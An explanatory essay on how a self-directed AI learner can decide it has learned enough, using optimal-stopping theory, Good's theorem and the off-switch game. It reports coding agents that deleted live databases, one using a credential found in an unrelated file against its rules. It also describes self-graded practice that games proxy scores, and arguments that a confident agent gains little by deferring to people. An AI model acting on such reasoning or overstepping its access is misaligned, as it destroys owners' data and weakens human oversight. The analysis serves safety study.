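# How an autonomous learner should decide it has learned enough

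## What it means for a learner to have learned enough

An autonomous learner is a system that chooses for itself what to study, practise or ask, and when to stop. The mathematical theory of choosing when to stop is called optimal stopping. In a textbook case, someone selling a house gets an offer every day and pays every day to keep advertising, and the theory gives a rule for which offer to accept. An AI system that directs its own learning has a similar choice to make, since each further round of practice takes time and computing power and may not improve what the system does afterwards. Unlike the seller, who can see how much each offer is worth, the learner must first find out how good it has become, often using only its own tests.

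Coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run commands, are a concrete example. A model learning to repair software needs broken programs to practise on, and good examples are scarce. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (Choi, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) therefore has one model make its own exercises. In one role, the model edits a correct program until the program fails at least one unit test, a small automatic check on what the code does. In the other role, it repairs the program and is rewarded if every test passes. The model attempts each repair four times. The bug-making role is rewarded for bugs of middling difficulty, and a bug counts against it if all four attempts succeed or all four fail, so the exercises get harder as the model gets better at repairs.

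Practice of this kind can carry over to real work. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) applied a version of it to whole software repositories, and the agent gained 10.4 and 7.8 points on two public benchmarks of real software problems. *SWE-growth* (2026) adds a fixed teacher model whose demonstrations the learner studies.

Suppose such an agent runs its own practice and, once it judges itself ready, starts repairing a company's live system with nobody checking each change. The published systems do not do this. Choi and colleagues chose which saved version of their model to keep, using 81 tasks they had set aside, and Wei and colleagues' agent does not control when its training ends. But Choi and colleagues' results show why the judgement would be hard. As training went on, their model's repair rate rose on bugs from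 a frozen copy of the bug-maker, but on bugs that people had written or edited, it rose early and then fell. A learner that tracked only its results on its own exercises would have kept practising while it got worse at the job.

A **stopping rule** determines, from what the learner has observed so far, whether it keeps learning or stops and acts. "Stop after repairing 95% of the last 200 exercises" is such a rule, but "Stop when the model is at its best" is not, because nobody can recognise a peak until performance has begun to decline. In an **early stop**, the learner stops while worthwhile learning remains; in a **late stop**, it continues after none remains. The house seller who waits too long pays for some extra advertising, while the self-taught repairer can lose its skill by continuing too long.

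The two errors can also occur together. Choi and colleagues added reference bugs, drawn from people and from other models' mistakes, to the practice material and rewarded the bug-maker for producing similar ones. This raised the model's average repair rate from 29.1% to 36.1%, and as few as 50 reference bugs helped. So when the model had done enough of its own exercises, and more would harm it, it still had a good deal to learn from bugs made by people and other models.

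The pass rate on home-made bugs is a **proxy metric**, a measurable score that stands in for the skill or goal that matters. If the learner decides from this score that it is good enough, its decision is **self-assessed mastery**, a judgement based on its own tests or beliefs. The alternative is **human sign-off**, where a person must confirm that the learner is good enough before it stops learning or starts to act on what it learned.

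### Facts, skills and wishes

An agent needs quite different kinds of knowledge to be ready for a live system, and an accident in April 2026 helps to distinguish them. The agent involved had not taught itself, but it had the kind of access a self-taught agent would need. It was doing a routine task for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, it ran into a credential problem in a staging environment, where changes are tested. It found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a block of cloud storage. The storage belonged to the live database, and the deletion also erased the backups. Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, reports that the resulting outage lasted more than 30 hours.

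Which database is live is a fact, and for a fact, "enough" may mean one look at a reliable record. More repair exercises add nothing. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) retells one developer's Reddit account of a similar accident in July 2026. If the account is right, the accident depended almost entirely on a fact. An agent gave a software tool the address of the working database where it should have given the address of a disposable one. The tool empties whatever database it is given, and the reset hit all 22 tables. A single check would have taught the agent enough. The hard part with facts is noticing that one is missing, because a learner that has never asked itself the question will not notice that it lacks the answer.

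Repairing code is a skill, and evidence of skill is a success rate over many tasks of a certain kind. The kind of task matters as much as the number of tasks. Choi and colleagues built a benchmark that keeps the programming tasks and tests fixed and varies only the origin of the bug. After ordinary self-play, their model repaired 63.7% of the bugs that people had planted in correct code, 31.5% of those in faulty model-written drafts that people had then edited, and 8.7% of the mistakes that a small language model had made unprompted. No single figure therefore describes how well this model repairs bugs. Evidence of enough skill has to come from tasks that resemble the ones ahead and that the learner has not practised on. *SWE-growth*, for instance, takes its practice and test tasks from different repositories.

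An agent can also store facts and skills in different places. *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning* (Liu and van der Schaar, 2025), a position paper on agents that manage their own learning, locates skills in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and facts in a separate memory store. An agent can add a fact by writing it to memory. Learning a skill usually requires retraining, although an agent can sometimes save a skill as reusable code.

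A learner also needs to know what people want. The PocketOS agent was able to carry out the deletion, but nobody had asked for it, as the agent later acknowledged in a message to the founder, Jer Crane. Pass rates give no evidence of whether the owner of a database wants it deleted. That evidence has to come from the owner, through instructions, past choices or the answer to a question, and it goes out of date when the owner's plans change.

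The case is only partly a failure of learning, however. Crane says that the firm had configured the agent with explicit safety rules, so the agent had at least some of the evidence it needed and acted against it. Learning more about people's wishes does not help an agent that disregards the wishes it already has on record. The agent's "confession" that it had guessed instead of verifying is not a reliable account of the cause because, as Live Science points out, a model produces such text from patterns in its training data and the preceding conversation.

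### How the stakes set the bar

How good is good enough depends on what the learner will do next. A small calculation makes the point. Say the agent makes a change that succeeds with probability *p*. Success is worth *G*, failure costs *L*, and leaving the system alone is worth nothing either way. Acting is better than not acting when *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, that is, when

*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

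In these examples, *G* is 1. In a sandbox, a sealed-off copy where a botched repair wastes about as much as a good one gains, *L* is also 1, and the agent need only be right more than half the time. On a live system where a botched repair permanently destroys data, *L* might be 1,000, and the threshold rises to 99.9%. If a backup always restores the data and the loss from the outage is only 20, the threshold is about 95%. If the backup works nine times in ten, the expected loss is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 118, and the threshold is back above 99%.

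The bar also determines how much evidence the learner needs. The last column of the table gives the number of consecutive successes needed to rule out, with 95% confidence, a success rate at or below the bar. The figures for losses are invented, and the rest are calculated.

| Job | Expected loss from a failure | Success rate needed | Flawless trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | 1 | 50% | 5 |
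| Live system, backup certain | 20 | 95.2% | 62 |
| Live system, backup works 9 times in 10 | 118 | 99.2% | 355 |
| Live system, no backup | 1,000 | 99.9% | about 3,000 |

The same agent, after 62 clean repairs, has thus learned enough for one of these jobs and far too little for another. The table also overstates the learner's reliability, because it assumes that someone fixed the number of trials beforehand and that the trials resemble the live work. Exercises that the learner makes for itself can be very unlike the live work.

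A learner may not know whether an action can be undone. Crane at first wrote that three months of reservations were gone. Two days after the deletion, he confirmed that the data had come back, and the cloud provider said that it kept disaster backups. In the July accident, the developer recovered most of the data from backups and other sources but had to rebuild the site. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes a worse outcome, in which the show could not air. An agent would have needed to know which of these situations it was in before it deleted anything.

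The inequality leaves out two options. The agent can keep learning, which is worthwhile if the value of information (the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it) outweighs the downsides of further learning. It can also propose the change and let a person approve or veto it, which is called deference. A lower success rate may then be enough.

### Why the learner's own grade is an alignment matter

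Deciding when a learner has learned enough is partly a problem of efficiency, of training neither too much nor too little. It is also a problem of AI alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people want, because the learner sets and grades its own exercises, and supervision ends based on those grades.

For each exercise, the agent built by Wei and colleagues writes the bug, the script that runs the tests, the program that reads the results, and a patch that hides the bug from the existing tests. The researchers added checks to this process. Tests that pass on the original code must fail on the broken code, every altered file must contribute to the bug, and the system restores the original test files before marking a repair, so that the agent cannot pass by tampering with them. These checks catch inconsistent exercises, but they are much weaker against consistent exercises that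 are unlike real work. For example, when the researchers simply told the agent to introduce bugs, it settled into making trivial one-line changes.

A person who relies on the grade an agent reports will have trouble noticing an error in it. Wasted practice shows up in the computing bill, but an early stop looks like success from outside. The agent reports a high score and declares itself ready, and the supervision that would have exposed the mistake then ends. Choi and colleagues saw their model's decline because they had a benchmark that the model had not made. The learner need not be deceitful for this to happen, since an honest report of a bad measurement does the same damage.

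This doesn't mean that people should keep the whole judgement to themselves. Liu and van der Schaar argue that fixed learning procedures designed by people fail when the tasks change or the agent's ability outgrows them, while constant human monitoring slows everything down. They point to Voyager, an agent that chose its own tasks in the game Minecraft and did better than with a curriculum written by experts. Their evidence is only a handful of case studies, and they say the claim needs systematic testing. They don't favour full self-direction either, because they think it risks unproductive loops of learning and a drift away from human values. One of their proposals is a gradual handoff, in which the agent takes over more of the judgement as its abilities, trustworthiness and transparency improve. This leaves open who certifies the improvement, and a human certifier can be careless too: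 Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of this coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts.

Anyone who wants to let an agent end its own training needs to determine what further learning is worth, given the decision that follows it, when to trust the scores meant to track progress, and who should confirm that the learner is ready.

Theory can prove which stopping rule is best, but only for a fully stated problem. The standard mathematics of stopping assumes the learner knows the probabilities of future observations, and a learner with a mistaken picture of itself has those probabilities wrong. Experiments can isolate a cause, but their results are narrow. Choi and colleagues isolated one by varying only the source of the bugs, and their main results concern a model of 7 billion parameters, small by current standards, working on single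 Python functions.

Observing agents in use captures real stakes and real users, but makes causes hard to separate. Accident reports prove that a failure can happen, but not how often. Usage figures do give rates, but only of behaviour. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which covers a study Anthropic published in February 2026, reports that new users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that people grant more freedom as they gain experience. Anthropic concluded that models could handle more autonomy than they get, citing an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Claude Opus 4.5, then a recent model, could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. By the arithmetic above, that success rate is the threshold for working in a sandbox.

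## How decision theory values further learning

Decision theorists measure the value of information in expected utility, the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that, under certain conditions, learning before acting never lowers expected utility if it takes no time, money or other resources. For a learner that meets those conditions, the only reason to stop learning is that continuing would use such resources.

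### Good's theorem

Suppose the learner must choose one of several acts, and the best act depends on which of several hypotheses is true. Before choosing, it can make an observation with possible results *E*₁, *E*₂ and so on, exactly one of which will occur. It will then update by Bayes' rule, which means that its new probability for each hypothesis is its old probability for that hypothesis given the result. Finally, it will choose the act with the highest expected utility. Write EU(*a*) for the expected utility of act *a* now, and EU(*a* | *E*ₖ) for its expected utility after result *E*ₖ. Good's inequality is

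∑ₖ P(*E*ₖ) · maxₐ EU(*a* | *E*ₖ) ≥ maxₐ EU(*a*).

The left side is the value of looking and then choosing, and the right side is the value of choosing now. The inequality holds because the learner can still choose *a*\*, the act that is best now, whatever the observation shows. Its best choice after result *E*ₖ is therefore worth at least EU(*a*\* | *E*ₖ), so the left side is at least the probability-weighted average of EU(*a*\* | *E*ₖ) over the results. That average equals EU(*a*\*), the right side, because the learner's later probabilities average out to its present ones. Looking is strictly better if some result that the learner thinks possible would make another act better than *a*\*. Otherwise the two sides are equal, and the observation has no value.

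Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why we should act on a probability based on more evidence if one based on less is also correct relative to its own evidence. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) shows that Hosiasson, a Polish logician, had published a closely related argument in 1931. Frank Ramsey had also proved a version in a note he never published, and Leonard Savage proved another in 1954. The result carries over to decisions made step by step. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) proves that an agent choosing its next action can expect to do at least as well if it sees additional past observations.

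Good's theorem shows that the losses from learning don't outweigh the gains on average, but learning something true can still lead to a worse outcome. Pettigrew (2024) gives an example in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*. Someone thinks that sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying in is worth 8, while going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, an average of 7, so they plan to stay in. They then learn, correctly, that it isn't raining, which raises the average for going out to 10, so they go out. If it is windy, they get 6 instead of the 8 they would have got by staying in. The average in Good's theorem also uses the learner's own probabilities, which may be wrong.

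### Whether to deploy or hold back

Suppose an agent has trained for a job and must decide whether to start. Deploying gains 10 if the agent is competent and loses 40 if it isn't, while holding back yields 0. The agent puts the probability that it is competent at 95%. The bar for deploying, *L* / (*G* + *L*), is 40/50, or 80%. Deploying now is therefore the better choice, with an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 40 = 7.5.

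The **value of perfect information** is the expected gain from removing all the relevant uncertainty before deciding. Here, an infallible examiner would change the decision only in the 5% of cases where the agent is incompetent, and would save 40 each time, so perfect information is worth 0.05 × 40 = 2. Real tests are worth less, so no testing programme with an expected cost above 2 is worthwhile.

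Suppose that 20% of competent agents and 60% of incompetent ones fail the available test, and that the results of repeated tests are independent given the agent's competence. Retesting on the same material would violate this independence assumption. Bayes' rule gives the figures below.

| Results so far | Chance of these results | Probability of competence | Value of deploying |
|---|---|---|---|
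| None | – | 95.0% | 7.50 |
| One pass | 78.0% | 97.4% | 8.72 |
| One failure | 22.0% | 86.4% | 3.18 |
| Two passes | 61.6% | 98.7% | 9.35 |
| One pass and one failure | 32.8% | 92.7% | 6.34 |
| Two failures | 5.6% | 67.9% | −6.07 |

A single test is worth exactly 0, because even a failure lowers the agent's confidence only to 86.4%, and it still deploys. Two failures, which happen 5.6% of the time, lower its confidence below 80%, so it holds back and avoids an expected loss of 6.07. Two tests together are therefore worth 0.34, which is more than the sum of their separate values.

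### When another test is worth its cost

Pettigrew points out that, in principle, one can simply subtract the cost of gathering evidence from its benefit and compare the result with the value of deciding at once or of doing something else with the time. The difficulty is that a test may be useful mainly because of the tests that could follow it.

Let *b* be the agent's current probability of being competent, and let *S*(*b*) be the value of stopping, which is the larger of 0 and 50*b* − 40. Each test costs *c*. With no tests left, the value of the situation, *V*₀(*b*), is just *S*(*b*). With *n* tests left, it is

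*V*ₙ(*b*) = max{ *S*(*b*), −*c* + E[*V*ₙ₋₁(*b*′)] },

where *b*′ is the probability after the next test and E is the average over its possible results. This is a Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, which defines the value of a decision now in terms of the value of the decision that follows. The optimal stopping rule comes straight from it: stop exactly when the reward for stopping now is at least the expected value of continuing.

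The agent solves the equation by working backwards. Suppose each test subtracts 0.1 from the agent's payoff, and it can run at most two. After a pass, a second test can't change the decision, so the agent should deploy, which is worth 8.72. After a failure, deploying is worth 3.18. A second test would lead either to a pass, after which deploying is worth 6.34, or to another failure, after which the agent holds back and gets 0. The expected value is 4.73, or 4.63 after subtracting 0.1 for the test, so the agent should test again. The first test therefore leads to 8.72 with probability 0.78 and to 4.63 with probability 0.22. Subtracting 0.1 for that test gives an expected value of 7.72, which is better than the 7.5 from deploying at once.

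The agent needs the second test only 22% of the time, so it expects to take 1.22 tests for a gain of 0.34. Testing is worthwhile if each test reduces value by less than 0.34 / 1.22, or about 0.28. This threshold assumes a limit of two tests, and it rises to about 0.38 with a limit of four and about 0.45 with no limit. The extra tests help because an agent that has failed twice still has a 68% chance of being competent, and further tests can recover some of the value it would lose by holding back for good.

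A simpler agent might look only one test ahead, valuing the next test as if it had to decide immediately afterwards. That value is 0, so the agent would deploy without testing if the test had any cost. It would stop too early, even though it had made no mistake about its own competence. If it had to take the first test and failed, it would value the next test at 1.55 by the same method and choose to take it. Looking one step ahead is safe when the value of another observation, once it has fallen below the cost, stays there. Here the value starts at zero and rises sharply after a failed test.

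### Learning when to stop

A real learner usually has to decide what to study next as well as whether to study at all. Cheng and Huan (2025), in *Optimal Stopping for Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design*, treat the two choices together. At each stage, their learner either stops and collects a final reward or designs another experiment, observes the result and updates its beliefs. They prove that, for any given method of choosing experiments, the optimal rule is to stop when

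reward for stopping ≥ E[reward from the next experiment + value of the situation after it].

Their proof works backwards from the last permitted experiment, as in the example above. The rule uses a comparison that accounts for what later experiments could reveal, rather than a fixed threshold such as a set level of certainty.

Cheng and Huan reward information gain, minus the cost of the experiments. They measure the gain by how far the learner's final beliefs have moved from its initial ones, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Information gain differs from the value of information for a decision. One test in the deployment example yields some information gain because it shifts the agent's beliefs, but it is worth nothing if it can't change what the agent does. Cheng and Huan note that the framework would also accept a reward tied to a particular task, which a learner deciding whether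 to deploy would need.

In practice, the value of continuing is too hard to calculate exactly, so Cheng and Huan train one neural network to choose the experiments and another to estimate that value. Training the two together can fail because the first experiments chosen are poor and reveal little, so the second network learns a low value for continuing. The learner then stops early and gathers no data about later experiments, so the low estimate goes uncorrected. To prevent this, they use a curriculum that at first overrides most of the learner's decisions to stop and gradually lets more of them stand as training proceeds.

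The effect was clearest in a simulated search for the source of a pollutant, where a moving sensor could take up to four measurements at a cost of 0.5 each. Without the curriculum, the learner took about 2.4 measurements on average. With it, the average was slightly above 3 and the reward was substantially higher. In one illustrated case, the learner trained without the curriculum stopped after two measurements with a total reward of −0.564, while the other took three and got 2.198. Early moves matter a great deal in this task because they determine where the sensor can go next. The curriculum wasn't always needed. At a cost of 0.8 per measurement, both learners ended up with similar rewards despite stopping at different times. In the pollutant search, ending the overrides too quickly made training unstable or left the learner with a worse policy.

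Fixed thresholds did worse than the learned rules in several comparisons. In a simpler task with a penalty of 0.5 per experiment, the learned rule stopped after about one experiment, whereas a threshold of 1.6 on the reward tended to continue until about the second and received less reward. In another task, experiments carried no penalty and the best policy was to use all of them, but thresholds could stop the learner too soon. A different threshold might have done better. The tasks were also small simulations, with at most five experiments and a correct model of how observations arise. The results support the mathematics under those conditions. They also reveal a bias that could affect any learner that estimates the value of further study from experience, since it can't observe the results of study it skips.

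### Where free information can hurt

Good's guarantee requires the learner to maximise expected utility, be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule, and face the same options and payoffs after learning as before. Neth (2025) examines these assumptions in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* because the off-switch game, a model of a robot that can ask a person before acting, relies on similar reasoning.

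Some theories of rational choice allow an agent to give extra weight to bad outcomes. One is risk-weighted expected utility, which the philosopher Lara Buchak developed and Easwaran (2026) extends in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*. The agent starts with the worst payoff and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function *r* of the probability of doing at least that well. Setting *r*(*x*) = *x* gives ordinary expected utility, while *r*(*x*) = *x*² gives less weight to improvements and more to the worst case.

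If the agent in the deployment example uses this second function and is offered one free test, it does better by its own standard to refuse the test and deploy. Deploying without the test has a risk-weighted value of −40 + 0.95² × 50, or about 5.1. If the agent took the test and failed, the value of deploying would be −40 + 0.864² × 50, or about −2.7, so it would hold back. Because the agent can foresee this, it treats taking the test as a 2% chance of losing 40, a 22% chance of getting 0 and a 76% chance of gaining 10. The risk-weighted value of that prospect is −40 + 0.98² × 40 + 0.76² × 10, or about 4.2. Making a learner more averse to risk can thus make it less willing to check whether it is ready.

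*Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (Campbell-Moore and Salow, 2019) describes the same pattern in a lottery with 100 tickets. One option pays $1,000 whatever the ticket. The other pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,000 on tickets 2 to 11 and $1,000 on the rest. An agent with *r*(*x*) = *x*² that values money at face value prefers the sure $1,000, since the alternative is worth about $990 to it. If it learned that its ticket was among the first 11, it would switch to the alternative. If it learned otherwise, both options would pay $1,000. Finding out before choosing would therefore give it the same payoffs as the alternative, which it now likes less.

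Buchak's explanation, as Campbell-Moore and Salow report it, is that information which could change a decision nearly always carries some risk of changing it for the worse. The chance of an improvement always outweighs that risk for an agent that maximises expected utility, but it may not for one that gives more weight to bad outcomes. An agent could avoid the problem by committing to a plan in advance. In the deployment example, though, this would mean taking the test and deploying whatever the result, which makes the test pointless.

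Imprecise probabilities cause a related difficulty. A learner with little evidence may reasonably give a range for its chance of being competent instead of a single number. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem doesn't generalise to such learners under plausible existing decision rules. Pettigrew describes an urn that illustrates why. It holds 30 red balls and 60 that are yellow or black in unknown proportion. A bet on "yellow or black" wins with probability two-thirds, while a bet on "yellow or red" wins with a probability anywhere from one-third to one. An agent that judges each bet by its lowest possible probability takes the first. Suppose it could learn whether the drawn ball is yellow. If the ball is yellow, both bets win. If it isn't, the first bet's chance of winning could be as low as zero, while the second's is at least one-third, so the agent would switch to the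 second. Looking therefore leads it to the bet it now considers worse, and it would pay to avoid looking.

Even an agent that maximises expected utility and has precise probabilities may have reason to doubt that it will handle the evidence properly. In the deployment example, suppose there is a probability *q* that it will overreact to a single failure and hold back when it should deploy. One free test can't improve its decision, and overreacting would give up an expected 3.18 in the 22% of cases where the test produces a failure. The test is therefore worth −0.7*q*, which is negative for any *q* above zero. Neth's general point is that any such doubt creates some situation in which the agent should reject free information. This doubt would be reasonable for an AI system, because physical systems can malfunction and exact updating by Bayes' rule is NP-hard, meaning that no known method can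 do it efficiently in every case. Even approximating it is NP-hard. However, Graves's *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* extends the theorem to an agent that is unsure what it has observed but updates correctly on that uncertain evidence.

A learner can also go wrong by taking a report at face value. Pettigrew imagines a handkerchief that is equally likely to be rose, teal or ochre. Its owner truthfully answers "rose or teal" if it is rose or teal, and "teal or ochre" if it is ochre. A bet pays 3 if the handkerchief is teal and loses 2 otherwise, so it is a bad bet beforehand. Someone who only rules out the colour the owner leaves out will think teal has a 50% chance and accept the bet whichever answer they hear, so they would do better not to ask. If they knew how the owner chose the answer, they could work out that "teal or ochre" means ochre and decline the bet, which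 would make asking worthwhile. A learner needs to take the same care with test scores, because what a score is evidence of depends on how the learner came to receive it.

Finally, learning can change what the agent stands to gain. If running two free tests creates a 5% chance that someone else takes the job, the agent's expected payoff falls from 7.84 to 7.45, so it should deploy at once for 7.5. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes that Good's theorem requires that the learner's acts not affect the probabilities of the states it is uncertain about. This condition often fails when other agents are involved, since they may respond to what the learner does, and extra information can then lower the learner's expected utility.

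The test in the example measures the learner's competence without changing it, but a round of practice is meant to change that competence and may reduce it. Good's theorem is about observation, so it is not contradicted by the coding model that lost some of its ability to repair people's bugs while practising on its own. The Bellman equation can still handle practice if the learner's state includes its skill as well as its beliefs. Cheng and Huan's sensor problem has this structure, because each measurement both informs the learner and moves the sensor. To apply the equation to practice, the learner needs a model of how practice will change its skill, which is much harder to obtain than the failure rates of a test.

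### The cost of working out when to stop

Calculating the value of another lesson takes time too. If a learner can choose among ten lessons, each with ten possible results, looking five lessons ahead means considering ten billion sequences. Around 1990, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a theory of metareasoning, or reasoning about which reasoning to do. They treated a computation as an action whose value is the expected improvement in the eventual decision, minus the loss from the time it takes. A program choosing a move in a game, for instance, should examine a position further only if doing so is likely enough to change its move.

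Finding the exact value of a computation leads to a regress. The program must consider what it might compute afterwards, which may take longer than solving the original problem, and deciding whether that calculation is worthwhile would require yet another one. Russell and Wefald therefore used approximations, such as valuing each computation as if the program would act immediately after it. This is one-step look-ahead, with the weakness already seen in the deployment example. Valuing a small group of steps as a unit helps in that case, since an agent that considered "up to two tests" as a single option would find the gain of 0.34. But there is no general way to know in advance how large the group should be.

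Another approach is to do most of the computation beforehand. Cheng and Huan's method uses 1,000 simulated runs for each round of training. After training, the learner needs little computation to decide whether to stop. This makes sense if the learner will face many similar decisions and the simulations resemble them.

The economist Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that people and organisations seldom know enough, or can calculate enough, to find the best option, so they look instead for one that is good enough, which he called satisficing. The searcher sets an aspiration level and takes the first option that meets it, raising the level if good options are easy to find and lowering it if they are scarce. A house seller who satisfices settles on an acceptable price and takes the first offer that reaches it, without estimating the chances of every future offer. A learner that follows the rule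 "stop after repairing 95% of the last 200 exercises" is also satisficing.

A defender of optimal stopping can reply that satisficing is only an approximation to it that takes less calculation, and that the aspiration level should be whichever best balances the gains from searching against the costs. In simple problems the two approaches can lead to the same behaviour. If the seller knows the range of likely offers and pays the same amount for each day of advertising, the optimal rule is also to accept the first offer above a fixed price. Simon would answer that the searcher often doesn't know enough to calculate that price, so calling the aspiration level an approximate optimum doesn't help anyone to set it.

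How much value a crude stopping rule loses depends on the problem. One of Cheng and Huan's tasks has exact solutions. When each experiment subtracts 0.25 from the value, stopping after one, two, three or four experiments yields 1.953, 2.047, 1.999 or 1.892 respectively. The worst of these is within 8% of the best, so there is little to gain from careful calculation. When each experiment subtracts 0.5, stopping after one yields 1.703 and stopping after four yields 0.892, so a badly chosen rule can lose almost half the value.

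The deployment example is closer to the first case, at least with two tests available at 0.1 each. A satisficing agent that aimed for the break-even probability of 80% would already be at 95%, so it would deploy without testing and give up about 0.22 out of a possible 7.72. If it aimed for 98%, it would test itself, reach 97.4% after one pass, and test again. By then it would take three failures in a row to make holding back the better choice. The one remaining test could not change the agent's decision, so running it would mean stopping too late.

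## Why an uncertain learner gains by asking for approval

The agent in the deployment example could use only its own tests, and two of them together added just 0.34 to the value of its decision. A person who already knew whether the agent was competent, and could refuse permission if it wasn't, would add 2, the full value of perfect information. So a learner can have its own reason to seek human approval, even if nobody forces it to. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when this reason exists. The paper is about when a machine would let a person switch it off, but its model applies whenever a machine can leave a decision to someone else.

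### The off-switch game

In this game, a robot is considering an action that would be worth *U* to a human, where *U* may be negative. The human knows *U*, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off. Both players get the same payoff, because the robot's only goal is to do what is best for the human.

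| Robot's move | Payoff if the human would allow the action | Payoff if the human would switch the robot off |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | *U* | *U* |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Propose and wait | *U* | 0 |

Suppose the human never makes a mistake, and so allows the action whenever *U* is at least 0 and stops it otherwise. Let *A* be the expected upside of the action, which is the probability that it would benefit the human times the average benefit. Let *B* be the expected downside, the probability that it would do harm times the average harm. Acting at once is then worth *A* − *B*, switching off is worth 0, and deferring is worth *A*, because the human removes all the harmful cases. Compared with the better of the other two moves, deferring gains

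*A* − max(*A* − *B*, 0) = min(*A*, *B*).

This gain can't be negative, so deferring to a faultless human is never worse than deciding alone. Deferring is strictly better if the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. In the deployment example, *A* is 9.5 and *B* is 2, so the gain is 2.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the result to Good's theorem, since the robot learns from the human's decision whether *U* is positive or negative. This works only if the decision depends on *U*. If a coin toss decided whether the robot went ahead, waiting would be worth some fraction of *A* − *B*, which is never more than the larger of *A* − *B* and 0. Russell, one of the game's inventors, similarly argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that a machine that can get no further evidence about its objective may as well average over the possibilities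 and act as if it were certain. Uncertainty gives it a reason to defer only if someone's answer could reduce that uncertainty.

### Booking a hotel

Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) gives an example that Neth retells and extends. Rob, an AI assistant, could book an expensive hotel for Alice but doesn't know whether she would like it. Rob considers every utility from −40 to 60 equally likely, so booking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice has a 60% chance of approving, in which case the hotel is worth 30 to her on average. Otherwise she refuses and gets 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, which is 8 more than booking outright.

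If Rob is more confident, with a range from −10 to 90, booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so asking gains only half a point. If the range runs from 0 to 100, Alice would never refuse, so both options are worth 50.

For ranges like these, 100 units wide and starting at −*m*, the chance of a refusal is *m*/100 and each refusal avoids an average loss of *m*/2. The gain from asking is therefore *m*²/200, as long as booking is the better guess. Halving the chance of a refusal cuts the gain to a quarter. If the interruption makes Alice worse off by 0.5, an eightieth of what the more confident Rob expects from the booking, asking is worthwhile only when the chance of a refusal is above 10%. If it makes her worse off by 1, the threshold is about 14%. Even if the loss is only 0.1, the threshold is about 4.5%, so Rob would stop asking well before it was certain that she would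 approve.

Learning from other sources makes asking Alice less valuable on average, though a single piece of evidence can make it more valuable, for example by casting doubt on something Rob had been sure of. If Rob can consult a faultless Alice, he gains nothing from extra evidence, because she makes the right choice anyway. If he can't, Good's theorem implies that he can expect to choose at least as well with the evidence as without it. So on average, he has less to gain from asking her as he learns. A learner with nothing left to learn about what people want can no longer expect to choose better by deferring to them, which critics call the problem of fully updated deference.

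### When the person makes mistakes

Alice may also give the wrong answer, or Rob may misunderstand her. Neth notes that a noisy channel could turn a "yes" into a "no", and that Alice could be lying, deceiving herself or answering strategically. Suppose that, with probability *e*, Rob receives the opposite of the answer that matches her preferences. In Russell's original case, the hotels she would like contribute 18(1 − *e*) to the value of asking, and the ones she would dislike contribute −8*e*, because Rob books some of them. Asking is therefore worth 18 − 26*e*, which falls below the value of booking at once, which is 10, when *e* exceeds about 31%. For the more confident Rob, asking is worth 40.5 − 41*e*, and the threshold is only 1.2%.

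The table extends the calculation to other ranges. The utilities are invented, so only the pattern matters.

| Range of utilities | Chance Alice would refuse | Value of booking | Value of asking, no errors | Error rate at which asking stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 40% | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −20 to 80 | 20% | 30 | 32 | 5.9% |
| −10 to 90 | 10% | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| −5 to 95 | 5% | 45 | 45.125 | 0.3% |
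| 0 to 100 | 0% | 50 | 50 | 0% |

Neth explains that Rob can turn down a free answer without contradicting Good's theorem, because deferring, unlike learning, requires Rob to obey the answer. If *e* is 2%, asking and obeying is worth 39.68, less than the 40 from booking outright. If Rob could hear the answer and then do as it liked, asking would be worth exactly 40, because Rob would book regardless of what Alice said. Even after a refusal, Rob would give a 16% chance that she would like the hotel. She would gain 45 on average if she liked it and lose only 5 if she didn't, so booking would still be worth about 2.8.

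The same thing happens with the single test in the deployment example. The test was worth 0 to an agent that could ignore the result. An agent that had to hold back after a failure would expect 6.8 from taking the test, compared with 7.5 from deploying at once. Human sign-off is also binding, which is why it offers protection and why a confident learner may expect to do better without it.

How much error a learner should accept from the person it asks depends on the stakes and on its own confidence. Asking is better than acting at once when *e* is less than *B*/(*A* + *B*). Suppose a coding agent is 99.95% sure of a repair worth 1. In a sandbox, where a failure loses 1, it should ask only if the person errs less than 0.05% of the time. On a live system with no backup, where a failure loses 1,000, *B* is 0.5 and asking is worthwhile up to an error rate of about 33%. This protects the live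 system only if the agent estimates the loss correctly. If it mistakes a live database for a disposable copy, it will use the sandbox figure and go ahead without asking.

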